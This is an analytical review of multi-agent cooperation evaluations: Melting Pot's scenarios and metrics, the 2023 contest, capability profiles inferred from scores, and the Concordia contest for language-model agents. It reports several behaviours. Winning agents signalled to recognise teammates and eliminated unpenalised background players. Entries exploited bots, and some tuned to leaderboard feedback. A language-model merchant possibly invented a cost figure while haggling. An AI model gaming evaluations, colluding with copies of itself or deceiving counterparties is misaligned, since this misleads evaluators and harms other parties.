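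In *universalisation*, the tester picks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) from the focal population and gives a copy to every player, so there are no bots. This shows what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. In Clean Up, a policy that leaves the cleaning to others scores badly, and so does one that always cleans and never eats.

Both the ordinary scenarios and universalisation penalise fixed roles. Suppose seven agents train together, and two learn to always clean while the other five learn to always eat. They do well as a group. In a scenario with six focal players, however, the tester draws each focal player independently from the seven agents, so one agent can appear several times and another not at all. The chance of drawing fewer than two cleaners is (5/7)⁶ + 6 × (2/7) × (5/7)⁵, or about 45%. Under universalisation, all seven players eat in five-sevenths of episodes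 and clean in the rest.

Leibo and colleagues chose this rule to favour agents that can take on whatever role is needed. It suits a developer who can't control which of its agents will meet, but one who can always send two cleaners and five eaters would learn more from testing that exact team.

### What the tests measure

The main measure is the *focal per-capita return*, the average total reward of the focal players:

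*R̄* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ E[*R*ᵢ]

The sum runs over all the players. Here *m* is the number of focal players, *c*ᵢ is 1 if player *i* is focal and 0 if it is a bot, and E[*R*ᵢ] is player *i*'s expected total reward, averaged over the possible draws of focal agents and bots. If three focal agents eat 300 apples between them, the focal per-capita return is 100, no matter how many apples the bots eat.

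The two secondary measures are the bots' own per-capita return and how equally they share what they get. For *k* bots with returns *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, counting any negative return as zero, the equality measure is

*Q* = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ|) / (2*k* Σᵢ *r*ᵢ)

If four bots get 10 points each, *Q* is 1. If two get 20 and two get nothing, *Q* is 0.5. If one gets all 40, *Q* is 0.25. (Leibo and colleagues describe this last case as 0, but their formula gives 1/*k*.) A high *Q* doesn't necessarily mean the bots did well, because bots that all do equally badly also score 1. The two secondary measures therefore need to be read together.

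### Agents trained for the group

The 2021 experiments compared three reinforcement-learning methods: A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. The ordinary version of each method rewarded an agent for its own score. A *prosocial* version shared rewards among the players, so that each agent learned to raise the group's average. The team trained one group of agents for each method and substrate, but did not train prosocial agents on substrates where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Every agent trained for a billion steps.

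The team rescaled the results so that the worst agent in each scenario scored 0 and the best scored 1. Two reference agents helped set this scale. One moved at random, and the other, the *exploiter*, trained directly on the test scenario.

Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones overall, and Stag Hunt shows one reason. Two players who both choose stag get 4 points each, but a player who chooses stag alone gets nothing, and a player who chooses hare always gets 2. The prosocial versions of A3C and OPRE scored about as well as the selfish versions in training, but their scores in the test scenarios were closer to those of random agents. They had met only cooperative agents in training, so they had not learned to deal with others who defect.

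This doesn't explain the whole gap. When agents share rewards, it is harder for each one to learn which of its own actions helped, and some learn to do little while others work. Stag Hunt is better evidence of vulnerability to strangers than the overall average, because the two kinds of agent had similar scores in training.

The result was the opposite in Clean Up, where only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents may need to switch between selfish and prosocial behaviour depending on the situation. The idea is plausible, but none of their agents switched well enough to test it.

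The bots' average return was higher with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, except in some games that the prosocial agents had failed to learn. In Chicken, prosocial agents raised the bots' return substantially, but the bots shared it slightly less equally, probably because only some of them found a cooperative agent to exploit. A developer who cares about effects on others might therefore prefer agents that rank lower on the main measure.

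In universalisation scenarios, every player is a copy of the same agent. OPRE scored badly in this kind of scenario in a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, although it scored well in training and in the game's other scenarios. Some of its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining work.

### Version 2.0 and the limits of its scale

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It also added *roles*, which let players in the same game have different views, actions or preferences. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, half of the 16 players prefer red berries and half prefer green, but berries ripen fastest when everyone plants the same colour.

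In 2021, V-MPO ranked first, followed by OPRE and A3C, but in the 2022 version A3C (renamed ACB) ranked first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think ACB rose mainly because they gave it PopArt, which adjusts for differences in reward size and which V-MPO had already used in 2021. The scenarios and computing setup had also changed. These changes make the average scores weak evidence that one learning method is better than another, although the larger 2022 study again found that prosocial agents did worse overall but better in Clean Up.

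The scale from 0 to 1 can also make ordinary agents appear better than they are, because its top is too low when the exploiter does poorly. The exploiter is meant to show roughly how well an agent can do in a scenario, much as a best response does for an Overcooked teammate. But in the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, it did no better than a random agent, and in several competitive scenarios the bots were too strong for it to learn anything useful.

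A very bad random agent can also make other agents look better than they are. In a game called Coins, random moves lead to a large negative score, which makes every other agent look successful, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, by contrast, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of competent bots.

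### The 2023 contest

Melting Pot became a public competition in 2023, with more than 600 participants. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers used four substrates, which contestants knew in advance: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, a Prisoner's Dilemma for eight players who collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and Territory: Rooms. In Territory: Rooms, nine players earn points from walls they claim and can eliminate one another for the rest of the episode.

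| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Could teams revise their entries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public scenarios | 4 | 73 | Yes |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios | 20 | 23 | Yes, using their scores |
| Final | All 51 held-out scenarios | 80 | 23 | No |

Each finalist chose up to three of its earlier entries, and the best one counted. Tešić and colleagues add that eight weaker entries played only 20 episodes per scenario in the final, so their averages are less precise.

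The organisers converted each score using the best and worst results from the baseline agents in version 2.0:

normalised score = (score − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

If the baselines ranged from 20 to 120 points, an entry with 145 points would get 1.25. An entry scores above 1 if it beats the best baseline and below 0 if it does worse than the worst one. The organisers averaged these scores over scenarios and substrates to rank the teams.

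Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1. Their margins of error hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers ignored the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on a few lucky episodes, but it could depend on the organisers' choice of substrates and scenarios. The top two teams did very well on a few substrates and very badly on others. Scores were not capped at 1, so a large lead on one substrate could make up for a failure on another.

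The held-out scenarios in the final test were also not entirely new to the teams. The organisers designed them to resemble the public ones and later judged that the two sets were more alike than intended. Teams could also see their scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios and adjust their entries in response. They couldn't see the code for the bots in those scenarios, but they could learn which changes helped against them.

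### A winner written by hand

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate and adjusted them after watching how the agents did, without using machine learning.

In Clean Up, the team's agents first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the others on the wall harvest apples. A cleaner switches to harvesting if it has seen no pollution for 20 steps or has recently seen enough other players in the water (two for the first cleaner, three for the second). A cleaner that has switched goes back to the river if it sees no apples for three steps.

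These rules suit a bot that cleans whenever one other player does. The bot joins the two cleaners, and when the first cleaner leaves, two players are still cleaning the river. With a suspicious reciprocator, the same rules should cause the failure described earlier, because the bot leaves when the first cleaner does. The agents might recover when the apples run out, but the rules include no step for identifying the kind of bot.

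In Territory: Rooms, the team's agents begin by turning and firing the beam that claims walls. If a neighbour doesn't make the same moves, they treat it as a background player and later try to eliminate it. The Southampton programs in the 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma contest used an opening signal in much the same way. The scoring in Territory: Rooms made this tactic especially attractive, because the ranking included only the focal agents' returns and eliminating a background player carried no penalty.

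Another team's rule-based agents also lined up at the start of Clean Up and assigned jobs according to how many teammates they counted. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-motivation Collaboration* describes the second-place method, which combined learning with preset strategies. That team's agents also used their opening moves in Territory: Rooms to recognise one another.

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, particularly when the teams had written their agents' rules by hand. This fitted poorly with the contest's aim of finding agents that achieve their goals in ways that also benefit others. The organisers had expected entrants to use reinforcement learning and assumed that learned agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots. They concluded that future contests should use several measures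 of welfare and rank teams on each substrate separately.

The contest still tested play with strangers to some extent, because the winning rules had to work with bots whose code the team had never seen. They worked better on average than any learned entry. But the programmers knew all four games, had 22 example scenarios and could anticipate most kinds of bot, so they did much of the adaptation that the contest was supposed to measure before the test began. The result is good evidence that these agents do well in these four games, but very little evidence that they could cooperate in a new one.

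Testing in an unfamiliar game would be harder to arrange. A policy for one Melting Pot substrate generally can't play another, because what players see and do can differ. The original protocol was designed to evaluate the training method, which takes a substrate and produces a population, but contestants submitted finished agents. Organisers could collect each team's training program and run it on substrates that no entrant had seen. Rules written for one game would then be useless, though the organisers would have to pay for all the training.

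### Use since the contest

The results from 2021 to 2023 mostly concern agents that learned each game from scratch by reinforcement learning. They provide little evidence of how well current language models cooperate. The contest's successor, *The Concordia Contest*, used language-model agents instead.

Reinforcement-learning researchers have continued to use Melting Pot, though not always to test agents with unfamiliar partners. *RPM* does use it for such tests. Its training method saves earlier versions of each agent, ranks them by score and has agents play as randomly chosen saved versions. The agents therefore train with partners of varying skill, as in Fictitious Co-Play, before being tested with unfamiliar ones.

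*CoDreamer (2024)*, a study of agents that communicate while learning to predict their surroundings, trained and tested its agents on four of the games but did not use the test scenarios. Its agents scored higher than two alternatives, but this shows only that they play well with the agents they trained with. The 2021 Stag Hunt results are a reason not to assume that they would keep this lead with unfamiliar agents.

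*One Policy, Infinite NPCs (2026)* used the substrates to train a single network to play ten "personas", then tested whether a program could identify the persona from a record of its behaviour. In Clean Up, the program's first guess was right 69% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, although the result varied considerably between the three training runs. This kind of method could make background populations even easier to produce, since one network would supply many bots. Testers would first need to check, as with the JaxAHT teammates, that a focal agent has to respond differently to different personas.

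## Inferring abilities from contest scores

The 2023 Melting Pot contest ranked its entries by their average score over 51 scenarios. An entry could earn a high average by cooperating well, or just by gathering apples and claiming walls quickly. In September 2025, Tešić and colleagues reanalysed the scores of 26 entries to separate these explanations. They estimated seven cooperative abilities for each entry, including reciprocity and convention following, along with a *base rate*, meant to capture how well the entry does when a scenario doesn't call for those abilities.

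### Why category averages mislead

A simpler approach would be to sort the scenarios into categories and average each entry's scores within them. But as Tešić and colleagues point out, a system that scores 30% in one category and 80% in another isn't necessarily better at the second kind of task, because those tasks may just be easier.

Comparing two entries within the same category avoids this problem, but a scenario can require several abilities at once. Suppose an entry scores badly whenever its agents join a large group of bots that already follow a convention. Its averages fall for both visiting scenarios and convention scenarios, so a tester can't tell from the averages which of the two is causing the low scores. To find out, the tester needs scenarios that involve only one of them.

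*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. The agent may fail because it doesn't realise that the hidden reward still exists, because it forgets which wall to go to, or because it can't navigate there. If it does well on other tasks that demand good memory and navigation, the first explanation becomes the most likely.

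Burden and colleagues turned this reasoning into a type of statistical model called a *measurement layout*. The tester labels each task with its demands and writes a formula that links those demands and the agent's abilities to the agent's score. The abilities are *latent*, meaning they aren't observed directly, so a computer works backwards from the scores to estimate which abilities could plausibly have produced them. Given these estimates, the same formula predicts the agent's score on any new task with known demands.

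Psychologists often estimate abilities with item response theory, which infers how hard each question is from a whole group's answers. Burden and colleagues object that the estimates can change whenever new test-takers join the group, which is awkward in AI because new systems keep arriving. In a measurement layout, difficulty comes from the features the tester has marked on each task, so the tester can profile an agent without other agents' scores. Burden and colleagues tried the method on 68 entrants to the AnimalAI Olympics, a contest in which agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. One marked feature was the distance to the reward, so an agent's navigation ability was measured as how far away a reward could be before the agent was likely to miss it.

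### How the contest model works

The Melting Pot organisers had recorded which of 16 demands each scenario made. Tešić and colleagues kept seven: reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure, being a visitor, and dealing with prosocial newcomers. They fitted the model to each entry separately.

1. Give the entry an ability θⱼ between 0 and 1 for each demand *j*, and a single base rate ρ, also between 0 and 1.
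2. For each of the seven demands, choose a factor. If the scenario makes the demand, the factor is the entry's ability θⱼ. If it doesn't, the factor is ρ.
3. Multiply the seven factors to get the entry's expected score in that scenario. Scores run from 0 to 1, after rescaling between the lowest and highest in the data.
4. Treat each actual score as a noisy reading of the expected one. Another number, also estimated from the data, sets how widely the scores scatter.
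5. Start by assuming that every ability value is equally likely and that the base rate is probably high. Then draw thousands of combinations of abilities and base rate, favouring those that fit the entry's scores. The average of the draws is the estimate, and the range that holds 94% of them is the uncertainty interval.

If δᵢⱼ is 1 when scenario *i* makes demand *j* and 0 when it doesn't, steps 2 and 3 give

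expected score in scenario *i* = Πⱼ [(1 − δᵢⱼ)ρ + δᵢⱼθⱼ]

where Π means that the terms for all seven demands are multiplied together.

For example, an entry with a base rate of 0.9 and a reciprocity of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.9⁷, or 0.478, in a scenario that makes none of the seven demands. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the expected score is 0.9⁶ × 0.5, or 0.266.

Multiplying means no ability can make up for another. An entry with zero reciprocity would have an expected score of zero in every scenario that demands it, however good it was at everything else. Burden and colleagues suggest adding instead when one ability can substitute for another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), a later application of the method, says the central modelling choice is how demands combine. It gives the example of a person with excellent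 spatial reasoning who can't drive because they lack the procedural memory to carry out the movements. Cooperation may not always work this way. An agent that never returns favours might still do well in a group with a clear convention to follow.

Absent demands also lower the product. Tešić and colleagues describe the base rate, ρ, as the probability of success when no demand is present, but their formula gives ρ⁷ in that case. This is why a base rate of 0.9 led to an expected score of only 0.478. A base rate of 0.8 would lead to 0.210. The effect of a given base rate also depends on how many demands the model includes. With ten demands, none of them present, a base rate of 0.9 would lead to an expected score of 0.349.

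### What the estimates showed

Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base rates. They also had higher estimates for some abilities, but several lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity, convention following and prosocial newcomers. Entries differed little on teaching, forgiveness or time pressure.

The table shows three of the 26 entries, with uncertainty intervals in brackets. Trivedi and colleagues describe Team 1's entry as the best by total score and Team 11's as low-performing. The last two rows show the formula applied to the estimates.

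| | Team 1, entry 3 | Team 4, entry 17 | Team 11, entry 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.84 (0.83–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.81) | 0.74 (0.73–0.75) |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.83 (0.76–0.91) | 0.67 (0.57–0.78) |
| Convention following | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) | 0.70 (0.62–0.77) | 0.64 (0.53–0.75) |
| Visitor | 0.97 (0.93–1.00) | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 0.60 (0.49–0.72) |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 (0.30–0.55) | 0.57 (0.38–0.77) | 0.77 (0.53–1.00) |
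| *Expected score, no demands* | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| *Expected score, reciprocity only* | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

A demand for reciprocity halves the Team 1 entry's expected score and leaves the Team 4 entry's almost unchanged, so their ranking reverses. The Team 11 entry also has a higher reciprocity estimate than the Team 1 entry, but its expected score is still lower when reciprocity is the only demand. This is possible because six of the seven factors are still the base rate. An entry with a high ability estimate therefore loses little when the demand appears, but it may still score lower than other entries in those scenarios.

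The contest's winner wrote its agents by hand, so the estimates of their abilities can be checked against their rules. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma game collect "defect" tokens whenever they can see any, then approach the nearest available player. They ignore how that player has behaved. The low reciprocity estimate of 42% is therefore reasonable. But Tešić and colleagues interpret each estimate as the probability that the entry has the ability, and 42% is oddly high for agents whose rules for this game contain no reciprocity. It is safer to read the number as a measure of how well the entry scores when a situation calls for reciprocity.

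Tešić and colleagues think the leading entries, both the hand-written winner and those that used machine learning, may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation. The high base rates are only weak evidence for this. Many of the demands occur in only a few scenarios, so most of the factors in a typical product are the base rate, and an entry with a high average score almost has to have a high base rate. Agents that were just good at moving around and gathering things would also have high base rates, and Tešić and colleagues mention general competence as another possible explanation.

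### How well the model predicts scores

To test the model, the team averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes. This gave 816 averages for most entries and 204 for the eight weaker ones that played fewer episodes. The team fitted the model to 80% of an entry's averages and used it to predict the rest.

They compared the measurement layouts with three general-purpose prediction methods. Linear regression adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each demand. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, and TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables. One of their measures of accuracy was *R*²:

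*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the method does no better than always guessing the average.

All the methods beat the simple average for most entries, though for several entries none of them predicted well. XGBoost and TabPFN were slightly more accurate than linear regression and the measurement layouts, so a tester who only wants predictions has little reason to use a measurement layout. The layout's advantage is the profile, since XGBoost doesn't directly show how each demand affects the score. Linear regression produces a number for each demand, but Tešić and colleagues object that these numbers depend on the mix of tasks in the test.

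The measurement layout multiplies abilities, which assumes that one cooperative ability can't make up for another. Linear regression, which adds the effects of demands, predicted about equally well, so the contest results provide little support for that assumption.

The test was also easier than it sounds, because the team split individual scores, rather than whole scenarios, between fitting and testing. Most entries had 16 scores per scenario. If the split was random, about 13 of those 16 would have been used to fit the model, and the other three to test its predictions. The result shows that the model can predict more episodes of a scenario it was fitted on. To test whether it can predict scores in a new scenario from that scenario's demands, the team would have to hold back every score from some of the scenarios.

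Trivedi and colleagues had fitted an earlier measurement layout to eight of the entries, using the four games and four of the organisers' marks. Averaged over the eight entries, the mean squared prediction errors in their appendix are 0.055 for the simple average, 0.026 for the layout and 0.013 for XGBoost. XGBoost had an advantage because it learned from all eight entries together, while each layout used only one entry's results.

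### From sixteen demands to seven

Some of the 16 demands were duplicates. The organisers had marked time pressure, partner choice and ostracism in exactly the same scenarios, and had always marked teaching and sanctioning together. Tešić and colleagues kept time pressure and teaching and dropped the other three. Their choice makes no difference to the calculations but affects how readers interpret the results. The ability called "teaching" could equally be called "sanctioning", because no scenario in the contest demanded one without the other.

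The team then removed another six demands because scores were not lower in the scenarios that had them. They reasoned that a demand should make a scenario harder, so an entry that lacks the ability should score lower. But scores could also stay high because most contestants had prepared well for that demand, or because the scenarios with it happened to be easy in other ways. Removing these demands may hide abilities that many entries had.

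It also complicates the finding about base rates. The model treats a scenario as having no demands if it has none of the seven that remain, even if the organisers had marked it for some of the other six. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the top entries did well without prosocial demands, but some of the scenarios they base this on may have required other kinds of cooperation.

The team's main comparison includes only entries for which the measurement layout had an *R*² above 0.25. Excluding poorly fitting models makes sense, although an entry can pass this threshold with almost three-quarters of the variation in its scores unexplained. The threshold also tends to exclude entries that cope equally well with every demand, because knowing the demands does not help to predict their scores, so their *R*² is close to zero. The most consistent cooperators could therefore be missing from the comparison.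 The published profiles can show that some low-scoring entries had higher ability estimates than some high-scoring ones, but not how common this was across the contest.

Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the demands are sparse and partly redundant, and say this may explain why the entries looked so similar on some abilities. They recommend that future contests avoid duplicate demands, include each demand in more scenarios, and choose demands that make scenarios harder. Organisers could run baseline agents before a contest to check that the demands have this effect. They also suggest that a future model could use demands associated with higher scores by reversing them, but there was too little data to try this.

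Another limitation is that the model does not account for which game an entry is playing. The earlier analysis by Trivedi and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each game and found that the Team 1 entry was the worst of the eight at the Prisoner's Dilemma. Many bots in that game cooperate until someone defects on them, then retaliate for the rest of the episode. The entry's low reciprocity in the later profile may reflect its poor play in that game. Tešić and colleagues propose that future models include an effect for each game, which would help separate a lack of reciprocity from poor play in one game that demands it.

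### Comparing two profiles

Two agents' profiles are easiest to compare if both agents played the same scenarios. Tešić and colleagues define a capability as a property of the agent that doesn't depend on the mix of tasks, but their model leaves out a lot that affects scores, so different scenarios could change the estimates. A tester could check this by fitting the model to each half of the scenarios separately and comparing an agent's two profiles.

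The marks and the formula also have to be the same. The two analyses of the contest used the same 51 scenarios, but the earlier one described the Team 1 entry in terms of games, defence and flexibility, while the later one used abilities such as reciprocity and forgiveness. The units differ too, since the later abilities run from 0 to 1 and the earlier model gave one entry a Clean Up ability of 2.22.

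Scores also need to be on the same scale, which is easy to overlook when the scale depends on the worst result in the data. Suppose an entry scores 40 points without a demand and 20 with it. If the worst score is 0, the demand halves the entry's result. If the worst score is 10, rescaling subtracts 10 from each result, leaving 30 and 10, so the same demand appears to cut the score by two-thirds. Because the formula is multiplicative, its estimates would change even though the entry played no differently. The contest profiles therefore still depend partly on who else took part, although Burden and colleagues designed the method to avoid this.

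Finally, a comparison needs uncertainty intervals. The reciprocity intervals for the Team 1 and Team 4 entries are 0.38–0.45 and 0.76–0.91, so the model's estimates clearly differ. For prosocial newcomers, the intervals are 0.30–0.55 and 0.38–0.77, and the difference could be chance. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two abilities are equal. Because the entries were fitted separately, a tester can pair random draws from the two sets of estimates and count how often one entry's estimate is higher.

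These intervals account for chance variation between episodes, but not for errors in marking which abilities each scenario tests. If a scenario marked as testing reciprocity actually rewards something else, playing more episodes would narrow the interval around an estimate of the wrong ability.

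## The Concordia Contest for language-model agents

The Concordia Contest, the successor to the Melting Pot contest, also tested entries with unfamiliar characters, but its entries used a language model and acted by writing English. The Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and several universities ran the contest in autumn 2024. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (December 2025).

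Concordia is a software library for simulations that resemble tabletop role-playing games. A language model called the *game master* runs the simulated world. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) explains that the game master receives the agents' actions in English and responds with observations of what happened, also in English. The game master also advances the clock and tracks quantities that need exact values. In the contest, another language-model component converted the events of each game into scores.

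### One model for every entry

Entrants wrote a *scaffold*, the code that writes prompts for the model and processes its outputs, but didn't choose or train the model itself. A scaffold can store memories, do arithmetic or prompt the model several times before choosing an action. Every agent used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small model from Google, and the rules limited the number of calls to it at each step.

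The scaffolds varied a good deal. The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground between the other agents while also considering its own expected profit. Another entry gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picked the one with the smallest expected loss. MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities based on how the other agents had behaved.

Because every team used the same model, no team could win by paying for a better one, and any difference between two entries must come from their scaffolds or from chance. But the contest can't show which scaffold would work best with another model. For example, a scaffold that repeats the agent's goal at every step may help only models that tend to lose track of it. The contest also can't show how much models differ in their willingness to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on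 cooperation* (2026) reports that this willingness varies across companies and model generations.

Gemma 2 is the only model mentioned in the computing requirements that Smith and colleagues list, so the game master and the other characters probably ran on it too. If so, the small model's mistakes affected the simulated world and the other characters as well as the entries.

### The five settings

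Before the contest began, the designers gave each setting *tags* for the capabilities they expected it to require.

| Setting | Situation | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites try to meet at the same pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
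| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking for higher wages and going to work | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance and need support at home | Negotiation, persuasion |

The haggling game takes place in a town called Fruitville, where two to four merchants bargain over several rounds. Suppose an apple cost the seller 1 coin and the buyer can resell it for 3. Any price in between leaves both better off, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. At a price of 2, each gains 1 coin, while at 2.80 the seller gains 1.80 and the buyer 0.20. A seller who is certain to get 2 should therefore hold out for 2.80 only if the buyer will accept it more than about 56% of the time, which may depend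 on how stubborn the buyer is.

In one contest game, a merchant named Maeve Parsnipvale tells a customer that her bruised apples cost her two coins each. She offers them at one and a half, then drops to one and a quarter when the customer proposes one. If she really paid two coins, she would lose three-quarters of a coin on every apple at that price, though she may have invented the figure as a bargaining tactic. The organisers used a language model to summarise how agents behaved, and its summary praises Maeve for balancing assertiveness with flexibility but doesn't address whether the figure was true. The organisers also had a language model rate agents from 1 to 5 on traits such as fairness and empathy. These ratings rose with the agents' scores, but a language model that overlooks a possible loss on every sale is a poor guide to why an agent did well.

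### The other characters

The organisers based the background characters on familiar kinds of people, such as naive altruists, stubborn bargainers and people who cooperate only if others do. Copies of an entry filled most of the roles in some scenarios, and the entry was in the minority in others, as in Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes. The organisers also gave each character a life history, with memories, a personality and a social position. Entrants couldn't see these details in advance, so each had to write one agent that could play many different people.

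During the development phase, entrants could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored with cooperative characters. The evaluation phase used 14 held-out scenarios with new characters. In some of these, the characters gave the agent no real opportunity to cooperate, so an agent that had learned to trust everyone would do badly.

The held-out scenarios used the same five settings but changed the time, place and number of players. They tested how well an agent copes with unfamiliar players and new details, but not with an entirely new kind of problem. Still, a single Concordia agent had to handle all five settings, while the Melting Pot winners could write separate rules for each game.

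The rules disqualified multiple or heavily overlapping entries from the same people, which excluded the Southampton team's 2004 method. They didn't stop an agent from looking for copies of itself in the scenarios where it filled most of the roles. Two entries, Secret AIgent and Sherlock, tried this but came 20th and 23rd out of 26 agents. Recognising teammates had helped leading entries in the Melting Pot contest, but it didn't make up for these two agents' other weaknesses.

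### How the entries scored

The contest attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered final agents. The ranking also included a 26th agent, a ready-made baseline from the organisers called the "rational agent". Smith and colleagues rescaled scores so that 0 and 1 were the theoretical minimum and maximum in each scenario, and the mean was 0.426. Results depended heavily on the scenario, with an average close to 0.9 in one.

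In the apple example, the seller can gain at most 2 coins, at a price of 3. If the scale runs from 0 to 2, an even split scores 0.5, and the two merchants can't both score 1 however well they bargain. A mean of 0.426 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents missed more than half of the available gains from cooperation. The comparison with the baseline is easier to interpret.

Only five entries did clearly better than the rational agent, and most of the others were similar to it or significantly worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 post, *Concordia Contest*, gives a more favourable count of 15 entries above the highest baseline. The two counts are compatible because most of those 15 entries lead the rational agent by margins small enough to be chance. Even MegaMind, in first place, was only 111 Elo points ahead of the rational agent, so on the usual Elo scale it would be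 expected to outscore that agent about 65% of the time.

### What the tags can explain

The designers fixed the tags before seeing any entries, so they couldn't adjust the tags to fit the results. Smith and colleagues used a regression model to estimate how each tag affected scores. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the scenarios test the capabilities the designers had in mind.

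If each scenario carried the tags of its setting, the contest provides very little evidence for separating the difficulty of a capability from the difficulty of a setting. In the table of settings, convention following appears only in Reality Show, so its apparent effect could come from anything else that makes that setting hard. Coordination appears only in Pub Coordination, always alongside hidden information and social networks. Persuasion appears in every setting except Haggling. The model allows for correlations between tags, but a haggling scenario that required persuasion, or a reality show scenario without conventions, would have helped more in separating the two kinds of difficulty.

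Smith and colleagues also fitted measurement layouts, which infer abilities from scores and task demands. They found that persuasion was the main ability separating the best entries from the rational agent, while the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These ability profiles depend on the same tags, so they have the same problem. They also exclude any tag that wasn't associated with lower scores and any agent whose scores the fitted model predicted poorly.

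### Five finalists and several rankings

Smith and colleagues give the number of finalists as five in some places and six in others. Their results show that six agents played in the final, the top five entries and the rational agent. They interacted with one another instead of with the organisers' characters.

The organisers used Elo ratings to choose the finalists. Because Elo can't represent cycles, they also ranked the agents with voting methods, which treat each scenario as a voter that prefers agents with higher scores.

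- *Copeland* gives an agent a point for every rival it beats in a majority of comparisons, and half a point for a tie.
- *Ranked Pairs* accepts these majority wins one by one, starting with the most decisive, and skips any that would complete a cycle.
- *Iterative Maximal Lotteries* looks for a weighted mixture of agents that no single agent beats on average. It puts the members of that mixture at the top, removes them and repeats the process for the rest.

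| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Iterative Maximal Lotteries | Final (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1= | 1 | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1= | 2 | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2= | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| xaurish_v2v | 7 | 2= | 6= | 3 | – |
| Rational agent | 16 | 14= | 14 | 15= | 5 |

MegaMind has a Copeland score of 25, which means it beat all 25 other agents. Iterative Maximal Lotteries puts super_agent, xaurish_v2v and taehun_cgcal in its second group, with shares of 43%, 31% and 25%. Three agents get unequal shares when they beat one another in a cycle, so no ranking of the three fits all their results.

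The choice of ranking method affected who could win. Taehun_cgcal won the final, but under Ranked Pairs it would have finished eighth in the evaluation phase and missed the cut. It came 13th under an experimental method that treats every run as a separate election. Iterative Maximal Lotteries would have excluded the loss-aversion agent, which came third in the final. Smith and colleagues' description of the top three as consistent across ranking methods holds for the final, but in the evaluation phase only MegaMind stayed in the top three under every method.

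MegaMind ranked first with the organisers' characters but last by Elo rating among the finalists, below the rational agent. This drop shows how much an agent's ranking can change with its counterparties. The voting methods place MegaMind fourth in the final, ahead of super_agent and the rational agent. The published ratings have no margins of error, and some of the drop may be chance. Still, a developer whose agent will mostly meet other capable agents has more reason to look at the final than at the earlier results.

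### Why scores fell after development

Several participants reported much higher scores in the development phase than in the evaluation phase. Smith and colleagues suggest that entrants may have overfitted their agents to the public scenarios, so the low final scores may understate what language models can do. Daily feedback made overfitting easy, and many teams adjusted their agents after watching the public leaderboard.

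The evaluation phase also introduced uncooperative characters, which would lower scores even for an agent that adapted well. Entrants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which disrupted their earlier comparisons. Rerunning the final entries on the development scenarios with the same model would help show how much of the drop in scores came from the new scenarios.

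The small model was also a handicap because it sometimes failed to produce a meaningful response, and entrants often saw agents say one thing and do another. Better scaffolding may have reduced these failures without making an agent any more cooperative. An online essay about such experiments, *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, points out that complex scenarios make it hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.

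### Whose cooperation counts

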